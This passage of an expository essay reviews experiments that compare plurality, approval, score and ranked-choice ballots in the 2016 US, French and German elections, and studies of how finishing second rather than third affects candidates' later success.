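The Fargo and St. Louis records don't show how the same people would have voted on a different kind of ballot. Several groups of researchers have therefore asked voters to fill in more than one kind of ballot for the same candidates.

### The 2016 American survey

Igersheim, Durand and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Voting Methods*, analysed a survey that the polling firm GfK ran from November 3, 2016, until noon on November 8, the day of the presidential election. They dropped 20 people whose answers were highly inconsistent, which left 2,347. GfK had randomly assigned each respondent one of two candidate lists. The first list, seen by 1,159 people, had only Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump, the Libertarian Gary Johnson and the Green Jill Stein. The other 1,188 saw these four and five more, including Bernie Sanders and Ted Cruz, the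 runners-up in the Democratic and Republican primaries.

Everyone voted by plurality, approval, score voting on a scale from 0 to 5, and IRV with up to three rankings, in random order. A separate question, the "honest assessment", asked how much they wanted each candidate to be elected, regardless of the candidate's chances, again from 0 to 5. The results for the four-candidate list were:

| Candidate | Plurality | IRV first preferences | Approval | Average score | Average honest assessment |
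|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 47.73% | 46% | 50.12% | 2.33 | 2.20 |
| Trump | 40.52% | 39% | 42.01% | 1.89 | 1.75 |
| Johnson | 8.25% | 11% | 20.65% | 1.59 | 1.30 |
| Stein | 3.51% | 4% | 11.52% | 1.30 | 1.03 |

Johnson's approval share is two and a half times his plurality share, and Stein's is more than three times hers, while Clinton and Trump barely gain. The approval shares leave out the 8 percent of respondents who approved of nobody. Counting them would lower Johnson's share to about 19 percent and Stein's to about 11.

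The IRV first preferences are close to the plurality votes, apart from a small gain for Johnson. Ranked ballots had little hidden support to reveal, since only 3.7 percent of this group gave their plurality vote to someone they hadn't rated highest. In the real election, Johnson took about 3 percent of the vote and Stein about 1 percent. Igersheim and colleagues note that minor candidates usually do worse in elections than in polls, possibly because voters fear wasting their vote. If so, the survey understates how much IRV could add to a minor candidate's official total.

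### Sanders and the honest assessments

The longer list produced a sharper disagreement between the ballots.

| Candidate | Plurality | IRV first preferences | Approval | Average score | Average honest assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinton | 31.38% | 30% | 39.78% | 2.32 | 2.11 |
| Trump | 27.78% | 28% | 33.73% | 2.00 | 1.77 |
| Sanders | 19.98% | 21% | 39.25% | 2.72 | 2.35 |
| Cruz | 9.73% | 10% | 21.46% | 1.93 | 1.53 |
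| Johnson | 4.54% | 4% | 12.16% | 1.50 | 1.07 |
| Michael Bloomberg | 4.41% | 4% | 11.65% | 1.67 | 1.26 |
| Evan McMullin | 1.73% | 2% | 7.60% | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Stein | 0.26% | 0% | 5.06% | 1.21 | 0.78 |
| Darrell Castle | 0.19% | 0% | 2.18% | 0.95 | 0.63 |

Sanders had the highest average honest assessment. He was also the Condorcet winner on the same ratings, beating Clinton by 54 to 46 and Trump by 57 to 43. But Clinton won under IRV. When three candidates remained, Trump had 39 percent, Clinton 33 and Sanders 28, so Sanders was eliminated, and Clinton then beat Trump by 54 to 46.

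Sanders again finished third when Igersheim and colleagues turned the honest assessments into rankings and ran an IRV count on them, with 31 percent to Clinton's 35 and Trump's 34, so tactical voting doesn't explain the loss. Like Begich in Alaska and Montroll in Burlington, Sanders had many lower preferences that the count never reached.

The ranked ballots still recorded those preferences. Sanders had only 21 percent of first preferences, but when the rankings are counted head to head, he beats Trump 57 to 43 and loses to Clinton by only 51 to 49. A defender of ranked ballots can fairly say that much of the difference between 21 percent and Sanders's approval share reflects what officials choose to count and publish.

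The limit of three rankings probably helps explain why Clinton narrowly beats Sanders on the ranked ballots but loses to him on the honest assessments. A Republican who ranked Trump, Cruz and Johnson had no ranking left to place Sanders above Clinton, but could still rate Sanders 1 and Clinton 0. Among people who approved of Trump, 13 percent also approved of Sanders and only 5 percent approved of Clinton.

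Clinton's IRV victory is less secure than it appears. The researchers resampled their data 10,000 times to see how often the result would change. They report 98.1 percent confidence in a Clinton win, but they also list Sanders as winning 15.1 percent of the samples and Trump 3.9 percent. That leaves 81 percent for Clinton, so one of the numbers must be a misprint.

Sanders clearly won under score voting. Under approval voting, Clinton led by half a point, effectively a tie. In their ProMarket article, the researchers name Sanders as the winner under both rules, though they mention the tie. They also acknowledge that score voting was likely to match the honest assessments because both questions used the same scale. The match is therefore weak evidence that score voting measures support better than other ballots.

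### Exclusive and inclusive candidates

Igersheim and colleagues describe Clinton and Trump as "exclusive" candidates and Sanders as an "inclusive" one. The terms come from *Who's Favored by Evaluative Voting?* (Baujard, Igersheim and colleagues, 2014), which reports a French experiment. An exclusive candidate has devoted support from one part of the electorate and meets strong rejection from most of the rest. Many voters like an inclusive candidate, but often not enough to give that candidate their only vote.

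On the score ballots, Clinton and Trump each got many 0s, many 5s and few scores in between, while Sanders's scores were spread much more evenly. For minor candidates such as Stein, the higher the score, the fewer voters gave it. Approvals followed a similar pattern, with an average of 35 percent of any other candidate's supporters also approving of Sanders, the highest figure for any candidate.

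Among the 100 voters who rank L, M and R, M is an inclusive candidate with the warm scores. With the cold scores, M is closer to a minor candidate with a small group of enthusiastic supporters.

Rated ballots favour inclusive candidates almost as a matter of arithmetic, since adding up approvals or scores rewards broad support. The experiments identify which real politicians have broad support and how much the official count leaves out. They can't settle whether broad, moderate support should beat a large, committed base, which FairVote disputes.

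Igersheim and colleagues also observe that score voting spreads support more evenly among the candidates. On the four-candidate list, Clinton got 33 percent of all the points awarded, Trump 27, Johnson 22 and Stein 18. Their shares under plurality voting were 48, 41, 8 and 4 percent.

Some of that flattening is probably spurious, because respondents seem to have given some points to names they didn't recognise. Few people can have had an opinion of Castle, the Constitution Party's candidate, who got 0.19 percent of the plurality vote and approval from 2 percent of respondents. Yet he averaged 0.95 out of 5, only 0.26 less than Stein on the same list. According to a Gallup poll that Igersheim and colleagues cite, about two thirds of Americans didn't know who Johnson and Stein were.

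### Limits of the American survey

On the four-candidate list, 74 percent of respondents approved of exactly one candidate, and on the nine-candidate list 49 percent did. The gains for Johnson and Stein came from a minority who approved of more than one.

Approval shares also depended on who else was running. Adding five candidates cut Johnson's approval from 20.65 to 12.16 percent, roughly the same proportional fall as in his plurality vote. Many respondents evidently compared the candidates and approved the one or two they liked best. Johnson's average score fell only from 1.59 to 1.50. Scores come closer than approvals to the independence from other candidates that advocates of rated ballots promise.

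Respondents mostly did not exaggerate their scores. On the four-candidate list, 45 percent of the scores were between 1 and 4, whereas a fully tactical voter would use only 0 and 5. But respondents had no reason to be tactical, because the survey did not decide an election. No one had campaigned for approvals or second rankings either. Sanders, who was no longer in the race, had also not faced the attacks that a nominee receives in the autumn.

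The Center for Election Science designed and commissioned the survey, and Hamlin was one of the four researchers. The Center's support for approval voting is most likely to matter in how the questions were designed, such as the three-ranking limit. ProMarket's article defends that limit as common on American ballots at the time. Some of the published results are awkward for the Center, including the high rate of bullet voting and respondents' reports that they were more likely to vote in a plurality election than under any of the alternatives.

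The Center ran a second survey after Ohio's 2022 Republican primary for the US Senate. Piel reports in *Would JD Vance Have won an Approval Voting Primary?* that J.D. Vance, who won the primary with 32.2 percent, had 55.6 percent approval, and that Josh Mandel's share rose from 23.9 to 46 percent. Vance won under plurality, IRV and approval voting. He was already the nominee when the survey was taken, which may have raised his approval among Republicans. Piel gives the sample as 26,260 voters but also says that every Asian respondent approved of the same losing candidate. This is implausible in such a large sample, so the demographic results in particular deserve little weight.

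### French presidential elections

French researchers have tested other ballots at polling stations. *Framed Field Experiments on Approval Voting* (Baujard and Igersheim, 2010) describes the method, which a team led from the École Polytechnique first used on a large scale in 2002. The researchers set up a second polling station beside the official one and invite people who have just voted to vote again on an experimental ballot. The participants vote at the end of a real campaign, although their second vote does not count towards the result.

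In the 2002 French presidential election, a crowded field split the first-round vote, and the far-right candidate Jean-Marie Le Pen unexpectedly reached the runoff against President Jacques Chirac. The approval ballots analysed in *Approval with Runoff* (2022) would have put the Socialist Lionel Jospin in the runoff with Chirac instead.

In 2012 Baujard and colleagues ran the experiment at five polling stations in Louvigny, Saint-Étienne and Strasbourg. Of the 4,319 people who voted there, 2,340 took part. Each participant cast an approval ballot and a score ballot, and the scoring scale was different in each place. The table compares the official first-round results with the approval shares, which the researchers adjusted to represent the whole country.

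| Candidate | Official vote | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| François Hollande (Socialist) | 28.63% | 49.44% |
| Nicolas Sarkozy (outgoing president) | 27.18% | 40.47% |
| Marine Le Pen (far right) | 17.90% | 27.43% |
| Jean-Luc Mélenchon (left) | 11.10% | 39.07% |
| François Bayrou (centre) | 9.13% | 39.20% |
| Eva Joly (Green) | 2.31% | 26.69% |
| Philippe Poutou (a minor candidate) | 1.15% | 13.28% |

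Hollande won on every ballot, but the order of the candidates behind him changed. Joly's official vote was about an eighth of Le Pen's, yet nearly as many people approved of Joly as of Le Pen. Bayrou won approval from 33 percent of the people who hadn't voted for him, but Le Pen from only 12 percent of those who hadn't voted for her. Le Pen fell from third place in the official vote to fifth under approval voting, and to eighth on a scale of −1, 0 and 1, which let voters give her a negative score.

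Less than half of Joly's gain came from people who liked her best but had voted tactically for someone else. In Strasbourg, where participants graded candidates from 0 to 20, 8.8 percent had voted in the official election for someone they graded below another candidate, and half of these had voted for Hollande. If Strasbourg was typical, no more than 9 of Joly's 24 extra percentage points could have come from voters who preferred her to the candidate they chose, and the rest came from people who liked their own candidate at least as much.

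The adjustment to national figures is a weak point. Participants were unusually left-wing, and 41 percent of those who revealed their official vote had chosen Hollande. The researchers therefore gave each Hollande voter's ballot a weight of about 0.7. This assumes that Hollande's supporters in three places liked the same other candidates as his supporters elsewhere. The bias was larger in Strasbourg in 2017, when *Approval with Runoff* found that 35 percent of participants reported voting for Mélenchon, compared with 20 percent of voters nationally.

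The official results of the 2017 French presidential election suggested that voters were rejecting the established parties. Approval ballots gave different numbers, and Baujard and Lebon (2020) argue in *Retelling the Story of the 2017 French Presidential Election* that these instead show the barriers between political camps weakening, including those between traditional and populist parties.

The pattern was much weaker in 2022. *Dataset Description* (Lebon, Baujard and colleagues) describes an online survey of 1,972 people, recruited to represent the French electorate, who voted by approval and then by either score voting or majority judgment. *2022 French Presidential Election* (Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon, 2025) reports that every method would have elected the same winner. The order of the candidates also stayed fairly stable between the official vote and two of the alternatives, unlike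 in the earlier French experiments. Baujard, Igersheim and Lebon attribute the change to how voters now see the candidates. Some of it might come from the switch from volunteers at a few polling stations to a representative sample.

### Small parties in Germany

Alós-Ferrer and Granić, in *Approval Voting in Germany*, ran a similar experiment in the town of Messel during the 2008 state election in Hesse. Germans usually cast one vote for a local candidate and another for a party list, and parties generally need 5 percent of the list votes to enter parliament. About half of the 1,909 people who voted in person took part, and 961 cast valid experimental ballots. The figures for the party lists were:

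| Party | Official vote in Messel | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| SPD (centre-left) | 38.9% | 53.8% |
| CDU (centre-right) | 36.0% | 44.6% |
| FDP (market liberal) | 9.0% | 32.6% |
| Greens | 7.0% | 36.1% |
| The Left | 4.9% | 12.3% |
| Animal Protection Party | 0.8% | 9.6% |
| Free Voters (local issues) | 0.5% | 7.1% |
| Family Party | 0.2% | 9.6% |

The official figures cover everyone who voted in person, while the approvals cover only the volunteers, so some of the difference could reflect who took part. But that can't explain most of the Greens' gain. They got 130 official votes and 347 approvals, so at least 217 of the people who approved of them had not voted for them.

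The Family Party went from about four votes to 92 approvals. Voters told the researchers they never read far down the official list, but read further when they could mark several parties. Some doubted that parties such as the Violets were real, although the official ballot they had been handed minutes earlier listed the same names. Under those conditions, an approval may mean little more than that the voter liked the party's name.

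Alós-Ferrer and Granić suggest that the three small parties at the bottom of the table would have entered parliament, because more than 5 percent of voters approved of each. As with Fargo's percentages, this depends on whether the denominator is voters or approvals. Participants approved of 2.25 parties on average, and none of the three reached 5 percent of all approvals.

Hesse's parties couldn't form a government, so the state voted again in January 2009. This gave a rare chance to compare approvals with later votes. Many SPD voters were angry that the party's leader had tried to govern with the support of the Left, and the SPD's share in Messel fell by 15.3 points. The Greens gained 7.9 points and the FDP 7.4. Apart from the CDU, which was nearly level with the FDP, these were the parties that SPD supporters had most often approved of alongside their own. The approvals therefore gave a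 fair indication of where disappointed voters might go. They were less informative about the Free Voters, who had 7.1 percent approval in 2008 but got only 1.6 percent of the vote in 2009. The Family and Animal Protection parties didn't stand in 2009.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,431 voters in Konstanz during the 2009 federal election. The Greens came third in the official vote with 20.1 percent, but first in the experiment with 58.1 percent approval. The Pirate Party, an internet-rights group, rose from 3.7 to 20.8 percent. Alós-Ferrer and Granic (2015) later pointed out in *Political Space Representations with Approval Data* that Konstanz had a Green mayor and an unusually strong Green Party.

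A Dutch study best answers doubts about experiments that rely on volunteers and on votes without consequences. In *Incentivized choice in large-scale voting experiments*, Artiga Gonzalez, Granic and colleagues (2024) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,240 people and donated money to the campaign funds of the party that won. Approval voting still shifted votes towards smaller parties.

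### Evidence for ranked ballots

The American survey found little difference between IRV first preferences and plurality votes, but a survey experiment by Simmons, Gutierrez and Transue (2022), reported in *Ranked-Choice Voting and the Potential for Improved Electoral Performance of Third-Party Candidates*, found that ranked choice voting significantly increased support for third-party candidates. "Significantly" here means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and the effect may still be small. They noted that American reformers often claim that ranked ballots will help third parties, but that nobody had tested the claim. Johnson's rise from 8 to 11 percent on the four-candidate list is in the same direction as their result.

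FairVote argues that ranked ballots also record second choices better. In August 2015 it launched an app for ranking the presidential candidates, and Penrose, in *Ranked Choice Polling Gives Fuller Picture of Voter Choice*, compared the results with an approval poll by the news site IVN. Thousands of people used the app to rank the Republican field. They ranked seven candidates on average, and more ranked the whole field than ranked only one. Respondents to the approval poll marked just under two on average, and 64 percent marked only one. Penrose concludes, as FairVote does about St. Louis, that people "approve" of more candidates than they mark.

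The two polls had different participants and different lists, since IVN listed the candidates of all parties together. Penrose also concedes that IVN's question, "for whom would you vote?", was badly worded, so many people may not have realised that they could choose several candidates. Voters can also rank a candidate seventh without approving of them.

The honest assessments from the 2016 survey allow a better test, because the same people also cast approval ballots. If we count a rating of 3 or more out of 5 as finding a candidate acceptable, respondents found an average of 1.2 candidates acceptable on the four-candidate list and approved of 1.15. On the nine-candidate list, they found 2.5 acceptable but approved of only 1.6. Penrose's argument holds up well for a crowded field, where approval totals seem to miss about a third of the candidates whom people find acceptable. In the four-candidate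 race, most people who marked one name apparently did so because they liked only one.

Penrose's other evidence comes from student elections at Dartmouth College, which used IRV from 2005 to 2010 and approval voting from 2011 to 2015. The winner's average total fell from 1,073 votes to 808, and one president won with just over 30 percent approval. Real elections on the same campus are more persuasive evidence than online polls. But final IRV totals can overstate support, as Peltola's did in Alaska, and the comparison does not adjust for changes in turnout or the number of candidates.

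### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different quantities. The rated-ballot experiments usually compare approvals with official votes or first preferences, so second and third choices count only toward approvals. A fairer comparison would set approvals against all the rankings on a ranked ballot, as the head-to-head figures for Sanders do. Compared this way, both rated and ranked ballots show much more support than plurality ballots.

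The studies also used different baselines. The French and German studies started from official votes, which people had cast under pressure not to waste them. The 2016 survey started from a plurality question in a poll, where people could safely name a minor candidate. This left less additional support for any new ballot to reveal. It affects IRV most, because first preferences can rise only if people had been voting for someone other than their favourite.

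In the French experiments from 2002 to 2017, between 11 and 26 percent of participants approved of only one candidate. Igersheim and colleagues suggest that French voters are used to choosing among several serious candidates in a first round, while Americans rarely see more than two. If so, American approval totals might rise as voters got used to the ballot, but French results are a poor guide to the first few American elections.

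All of these experiments change the ballot after the parties have chosen their candidates and run their campaigns. Baujard and colleagues say their study doesn't predict what would have happened in 2012 under another rule, because the candidates and their platforms might have been different. Le Pen won 17.9 percent of the vote although most other voters rejected her, and under approval voting she would have had a reason to court them.

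## How election results shape who looks able to win and who runs again

Libertarian Gary Johnson won about 3 percent of the vote in the 2016 presidential election, but 21 percent of respondents approved of him in the survey taken just before it. Whether the larger figure would have helped Johnson or his party later depends on how people react to such figures.

Popularity is how well voters like a candidate. Viability is a candidate's perceived chance of winning, which depends on both what people want and what they expect others to do. A formal threshold is a requirement set by rule, such as a minimum share of the vote, that a candidate meets or misses regardless of what people believe.

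A popular candidate can be eliminated before the final round. *Politics is so much worse because we use an atrocious 18th century voting system* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), an interview with Hamlin, discusses Louisiana's 1991 election for governor, in which all the candidates ran together and the top two went on to a runoff. Polls indicated that the moderate incumbent, Buddy Roemer, would easily have beaten either main rival head to head. But Roemer missed the runoff, in which Edwin Edwards, already notorious for corruption, defeated David Duke, a former Ku Klux Klan leader.

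### The argument that low totals keep candidates out

Hamlin's case for approval voting includes a claim about future elections, which has four steps:

1. Choose-one ballots, and to some extent IRV counts, understate the support for third parties and independents.
2. Voters, donors, journalists and parties treat the published figures as evidence of viability.
3. Their judgements of viability decide which candidates get backing, and therefore who stands.
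4. A ballot that showed support more fully would let these candidates build on each result and would bring in others who now stay out.

The experiments support the first step for choose-one ballots, though less clearly for IRV. The two middle steps are claims about how people respond to results, which researchers can test even where the ballot hasn't changed. Testing the last step requires evidence from places that have changed their ballots.

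In the interview *Democratic Primary Gets Rare Glimpse at Sane Polling*, Hamlin describes a downward cycle. A candidate polls badly, so supporters fear wasting their votes and tell the next pollster they will vote for someone else. The candidate then polls worse, loses press attention and has fewer chances to win anyone over. Hamlin calls the resulting support "artificially low" and says that under approval voting, voters would mark a losing candidate to give the candidate legitimacy.

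Hamlin's main example of someone who stayed out is Michael Bloomberg, who, by Hamlin's account, didn't run for president in 2016 because he feared splitting the vote with Hillary Clinton and electing Donald Trump. A more generous measure of support wouldn't have removed that fear, although a ballot that prevents vote splitting might have. In the 2016 survey, Bloomberg had 4 percent support on the choose-one ballot and 12 percent approval, which would hardly have made him look able to win.

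Hamlin also says that people judge viability by money and name recognition. If so, published totals are only one influence, and a better total would help a candidate less if they still lacked both. The reply is that totals, money and name recognition reinforce each other, so improving one might improve the others.

### Cut-offs in polls and votes

Thresholds are the simplest way for a low figure to hurt a candidate, because they do so even when everyone interprets the figure correctly. The Commission on Presidential Debates, which organised the general-election debates up to 2020, invited only candidates who averaged at least 15 percent in national polls. Neither Johnson nor the Green candidate, Jill Stein, qualified for any debate in 2016. Under federal law, a party can receive public money for its next presidential campaign if its candidate won at least 5 percent of the popular vote, which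 neither did. Many states also let a party keep its place on the ballot if it won a set share of the vote at the previous election. Other parties have to collect signatures, and Hamlin says some states require more than 100,000 for some offices.

A candidate near one of these thresholds could gain a lot from a small change in how pollsters or officials measure support. Johnson's 21 percent approval would have qualified him for the debates if the Commission had accepted approval polls. But his approval was only 12 percent among respondents who saw nine candidates, so whether he qualified would have depended on which candidates the pollster listed.

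Organisers can also change the threshold. The 15 percent rule was meant to admit candidates with a realistic chance of winning a choose-one election. If approval polls raised almost every candidate's figure, the Commission could reasonably have required 30 percent.

The 2020 Democratic primary shows what might happen when every candidate's polling figures rise together. More than 25 candidates ran, and the party used polls to decide who could debate. Twenty took part in the first debate and about ten in later ones. In a poll for The Economist, YouGov asked the same people to name one choice and then to select every candidate they were considering. Andrew Yang rose from 3 percent on the first question to 12 percent on the second. Cory Booker and Beto O'Rourke gained more and passed him, reaching the twenties, while Joe Biden went from slightly ahead of Elizabeth Warren to slightly behind her.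 If the party had used the second question, Yang would have had a better chance of qualifying under a rule that required a fixed percentage, but might have had a worse one under a rule that admitted a fixed number of candidates, because others had overtaken him.

Hamlin warns that this was not quite an approval poll, because respondents were naming candidates they might choose in an ordinary primary. Someone who liked Yang but already thought he could not win might have left him out.

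### Votes cast with the next election in mind

Some voters use their ballots to influence how a result will look. In *Voting as Communicating*, Piketty (2000) models people who care who wins the current election but also want to communicate their views about their favourite candidate. They hope to change other voters' opinions, or the parties' positions, before a later election, so they may find it worthwhile to vote for a candidate who is sure to lose.

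Castanheira (2003), in *Why Vote For Losers?*, explains why parties might respond to votes for losing candidates. Parties want to win but don't know exactly where the median voter (the one with half the electorate on either side) stands, and these votes give them information about that position. A large vote for an extreme party can therefore draw a mainstream party towards it, even though the extreme party wins nothing. Hamlin similarly argues that a frontrunner may adopt the policies of a rival with a high approval total, and that voters who care about those policies lose little when this happens.

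Protest votes can be hard to interpret, however. *A Theory of Protest Voting* (Myatt, 2017) considers supporters of a mainstream candidate who might vote for a single-issue party to shift the candidate's policy. If too many do so, an opponent they dislike wins. Supporters who expect many others to protest are therefore less willing to do so themselves, because the protest will probably succeed without them and the risk of electing the opponent is greater. As a result, a single-issue party can get fewer votes when enthusiasm for its cause is higher.

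*Protest voting in the laboratory* (2020) reports the first laboratory experiment on this theory. Myatt's type of model predicts that when a protest becomes more popular, each person becomes more reluctant to join it, which fully offsets the rise in popularity. Participants did become more reluctant, but not enough to cancel the rise, so protest candidates still gained when their cause became more popular.

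Plurality totals can also exaggerate a minor party's support. *Protest Voting in Plurality Elections* (2010) describes voters who abandon a favourite with a good chance of winning and vote for a minor party, hoping the lost votes will push their favourite to do better in future. Winners may also read results as messages. *Voting as communicating* (McMurray, 2016) presents a model in which a large margin of victory gives the winner a mandate for bolder policy changes.

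Approval voting and IRV make such messages easier to send. A voter can approve a minor candidate, or rank one first, and still help a frontrunner, so more people can do it and the candidate's total should depend less on voters' guesses about what others will do. But major parties may also have less reason to respond. Under plurality voting, a major party that ignores a protest loses votes. Under approval voting it may keep those voters' approvals, and under IRV it may get their ballots back as transfers. None of these models shows which effect is larger under approval voting or IRV.

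### Second and third place in Brazil, India and Canada

Candidates who do well once are usually better candidates and would do well again anyway, so it is hard to tell whether the results themselves affect later elections. Anagol and Fujiwara (2014), in *The Runner-Up Effect*, addressed this by comparing second- and third-place candidates who had almost tied with each other. Their data covered more than 60,000 plurality elections with at least three candidates, for mayors in Brazil, state assemblies and the federal lower house in India, and the House of Commons in Canada.

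Neither the second-place nor the third-place candidate won office, and the rules gave the runner-up no advantage at the next election. If one had 25.1 percent and the other 24.9, chance could easily have reversed their order. Anagol and Fujiwara used a regression discontinuity design. They plotted candidates' later success against the gap between second and third place, fitted a separate line for each group, and measured the jump between the lines where the gap is zero. Popularity changes smoothly as the gap closes, but a candidate's place changes all at once, so the jump measures the effect of place alone. As a check, they looked for a jump in the candidates' success at the previous election and found none.

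| Elections | Third-placed candidates who ran again | Effect of placing second | Third-placed candidates who won next time | Effect of placing second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazilian mayors | 30.3% | +9.4 points | 9.4% | +8.3 points |
| Indian state assemblies | 31.9% | +4.4 points | 7.8% | +3.4 points |
| Indian federal elections | 23.6% | +4.8 points | 6.2% | +2.7 points |
| Canadian House of Commons | 16.8% | +4.6 points | 2.4% | no clear effect |

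The third-place figures are estimates for a candidate tied with the runner-up. In Brazil, placing second rather than third nearly doubles such a candidate's chance of becoming mayor at the next election. It also raises the chance of running again by 9.4 percentage points, slightly more than the 8.3 points gained by narrowly winning rather than narrowly losing. The Indian state results are about as reliable as Brazil's, while the federal ones come from fewer elections and vary more with the method of estimation. In Canada, sitting members usually keep their seats, so few losers of any rank win next time and an effect would be hard to detect.

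Running more often explains only part of why runners-up win the next election more often than third-placed candidates. In Brazil, finishing second instead of third raises a candidate's chance of running in the next election by 9.4 percentage points and of winning it by 8.3 points. If running more often explained the whole increase in wins, 88 percent of the candidates who ran only because they had finished second would have to win. Near-tied third-placed candidates who run again win only 31 percent of the time. Anagol and Fujiwara estimate that placing second raises the chance of winning by 10.3 to 20.9 points for a Brazilian candidate who runs.

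The same comparison for third and fourth place showed no robust effect on running or on winning. If people simply favoured whoever had the better rank, finishing third should also have helped.

### Why second place matters

Anagol and Fujiwara think the main reason is coordination. Suppose the winner gets 40 percent of the vote and two rivals get about 25 percent each. Voters who prefer either rival to the winner could win next time by uniting behind one of them, but they have to agree on which. The rival who finished second is the obvious choice, even if only a handful of votes separated the two.

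This fits the theory behind Duverger's law, the tendency of plurality elections to settle on two serious contenders. In models of tactical voting, either two candidates take nearly all the votes or the second and third tie, because their supporters can't tell whom to abandon. Any small difference can break the tie. In laboratory experiments, too, when participants had to agree on one of two candidates to defeat a third, the one who had been ahead in early rounds tended to win the later ones.

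Several of Anagol and Fujiwara's findings support the explanation:

- In Brazil, second place raised the chance of winning next time by 9.3 points where the second and third candidates together had more votes than the winner, and by 3.6 points where they didn't.
- The effects were larger where those two candidates came from parties with similar platforms. In Indian state elections, a second-placed party was 6.9 points more likely to run again if the third party was similar, against a statistically insignificant 1.2 points if it wasn't.
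- In 144 close Brazilian elections, polling stations that had favoured the third-placed candidate gave more votes to the runner-up next time. Each extra point for that candidate, taken from the winner, went with about 0.15 points more for the runner-up.

Polling-station totals can't show whether voters worked this out themselves or followed local politicians who had. Anagol and Fujiwara leave that question open and accept that the runner-up label may simply impress some people.

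They found little evidence for the role Hamlin gives the press. In close Canadian races, newspapers mentioned second- and third-placed candidates about equally often before the election, after it, and in the run-up to the next one. In Brazil, the effect was no larger in municipalities with an AM radio station. This only shows that journalists didn't favour one of two nearly equal losers. Journalists may still treat a candidate with 3 percent of the vote very differently from one with 20 percent.

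Khalil, Oak and Ponnusamy (2024), in *The heterogeneous role of party affiliation in the runner-up effect*, find that only runners-up without a major party's backing do significantly better than third-placed candidates at the next election. They suggest that parties and voters also treat that backing as a sign of quality. This finding helps Hamlin's argument, because choose-one ballots are most likely to understate support for independents and small parties.

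However, the candidates in Anagol and Fujiwara's comparison were already serious contenders. Where second and third place nearly tied, their average vote share ranged from 21 percent in Canada to 27 percent in Brazil. Anagol and Fujiwara left out the United States because it has so few meaningful third candidates. Their results don't show what would happen to someone like Johnson, who is far from second place on any ballot.

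Uniting behind the runner-up can also be a mistake. Among the 100 voters who rank L, M and R, R comes second under plurality voting and so looks like the candidate to unite behind against L. But R would lose to L head to head, while M, who finishes last, would beat L.

### French elections with two rounds

Anagol and Fujiwara could see who ran again but not who considered running again but decided against it. French local and parliamentary elections reveal some of those decisions, because candidates who qualify for the second round can withdraw before it. The second round is held a week after the first if nobody wins outright. The top two candidates qualify, along with anyone above a threshold, which in parliamentary elections has been 12.5 percent of registered voters since 1976. Because many people don't vote, that comes to about a fifth of the valid votes in an average race.

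*Coordination and Bandwagon Effects* (Granzier, Pons and Tricaud, 2019) applied the same method to 22,557 of these races between 1958 and 2017. The table shows how often the lower-placed of two nearly tied candidates stayed in and won, and how much placing higher increased those chances.

| Places compared | Lower-placed candidate stayed in | Effect of the higher place | Lower-placed candidate won | Effect of the higher place |
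|---|---|---|---|---|
| First and second | 94.1% | +5.6 points | 45.8% | +5.8 points |
| Second and third | 57.2% | +23.5 points | 4.8% | +9.9 points |
| Third and fourth | 30.0% | +14.6 points | 0.5% | +2.2 points |

Placing second instead of third in the first round triples a candidate's chance of winning. Part of this comes from third-placed candidates withdrawing, but voters also switch to the second-placed candidate. Among candidates who stay in, placing second instead of third adds at least 4 percentage points to the vote share and at least 6.9 points to the chance of winning. Unlike Anagol and Fujiwara, Granzier and colleagues find that placing third instead of fourth also raises the chance of winning. Fourth-placed candidates withdraw more often, but the estimates imply that this explains less than half of the difference in winning and that voters' choices explain the rest. Those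 estimates are imprecise because so few candidates in third or fourth place win. French parties have a week to decide who should step aside, and a crowded second round gives both parties and voters a reason to take every rank into account.

Allied parties often agree that the lower-placed candidate will withdraw after the first round, so a difference of a few votes can end a campaign. When the second and third candidates belong to the same political camp, finishing second rather than third raises a candidate's chance of staying in the race by 62.7 percentage points and of winning by 22.3 points. When they belong to different camps, the effects are 5.2 and 4.1 points.

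The order of finish matters even when only two candidates qualify, with no third candidate to unite against. In those races, placing first instead of second raises the chance of winning by 5.9 percentage points. Some of this comes from agreements between left-wing parties, whose second-placed candidates often withdraw and leave the first unopposed. Granzier and colleagues attribute the rest to a bandwagon effect, in which some voters like to support the winner. They estimate it shifts between 1.0 and 1.9 percent of the vote.

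The evidence for bandwagon effects is weaker than the evidence for coordination. In near-ties between candidates from different camps, neither candidate withdrew, so any effect had to come from voters. In these races, the estimated effect on winning was 4.9 points, just short of conventional statistical significance, and the estimated effect on vote share was close to zero.

Voters could easily have known how close these races were. Granzier and colleagues collected 76,679 newspaper articles published between the two rounds of elections since 1997 and found that candidates who narrowly placed higher got no more coverage than those just below them. In a sample they read, about 80 percent of the articles that reported results gave the vote shares or described how close the race was, and fewer than 10 percent gave only the order. Campaign spending didn't differ either, though donors had little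 time to react in the week between rounds.

Granzier and colleagues also studied 4,075 races in 19 other countries with two-round parliamentary elections. Placing first instead of second in the first round raised a candidate's chance of winning the election by 7.6 percentage points, and placing second instead of third raised it by 15.8. The second estimate uses only about 300 races and is much less precise. The effects on whether candidates stayed in the race were small or uncertain, so the gains in those countries seem to have come more from voters and less from party agreements.

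### Larger totals and a different order

The two studies give good evidence that election results influence who looks able to win, and that this affects who runs and who wins later. This supports the middle part of Hamlin's argument, but the studies specifically show an effect of finishing order. Candidates with nearly the same vote share had different futures because one finished higher, so people respond to the order of finish as well as to vote shares.

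Neither study compares vote totals from ranked and rated ballots, so this is an inference. If finishing order matters this much, a fuller measure of support should help a candidate most when it moves them past a rival or across a formal threshold. It should help less when it only raises their total.

The earlier experiments include both cases. In the 2012 French experiment, the Green candidate Eva Joly gained much support but stayed sixth, while the centrist François Bayrou rose from fifth to third. Bernie Sanders rose from third to second on the longer American list, and Johnson stayed third on the shorter one. By this reasoning, Bayrou and Sanders had more to gain from approval totals than Joly did, and Johnson's gain would have depended on the debate organisers.

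Ranked ballots can also change the order of candidates if officials publish more of the rankings. Nick Begich finished third in Alaska's official count in 2022 but first in the head-to-head results. A table of those results on election night would have shown Republicans which of their two candidates could beat Mary Peltola. Begich later won the seat, but he had the backing of a major party's voters and a well-known family name.

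The inference could understate how much a larger vote share helps a candidate. These studies compare candidates with equal shares, so they can't measure the effect of a rise from 3 to 20 percent that leaves the order unchanged. Such a rise might well attract donors, volunteers and better candidates. Granzier and colleagues cite research on American presidential primaries in which voters learned from earlier vote shares and changed their choices accordingly.

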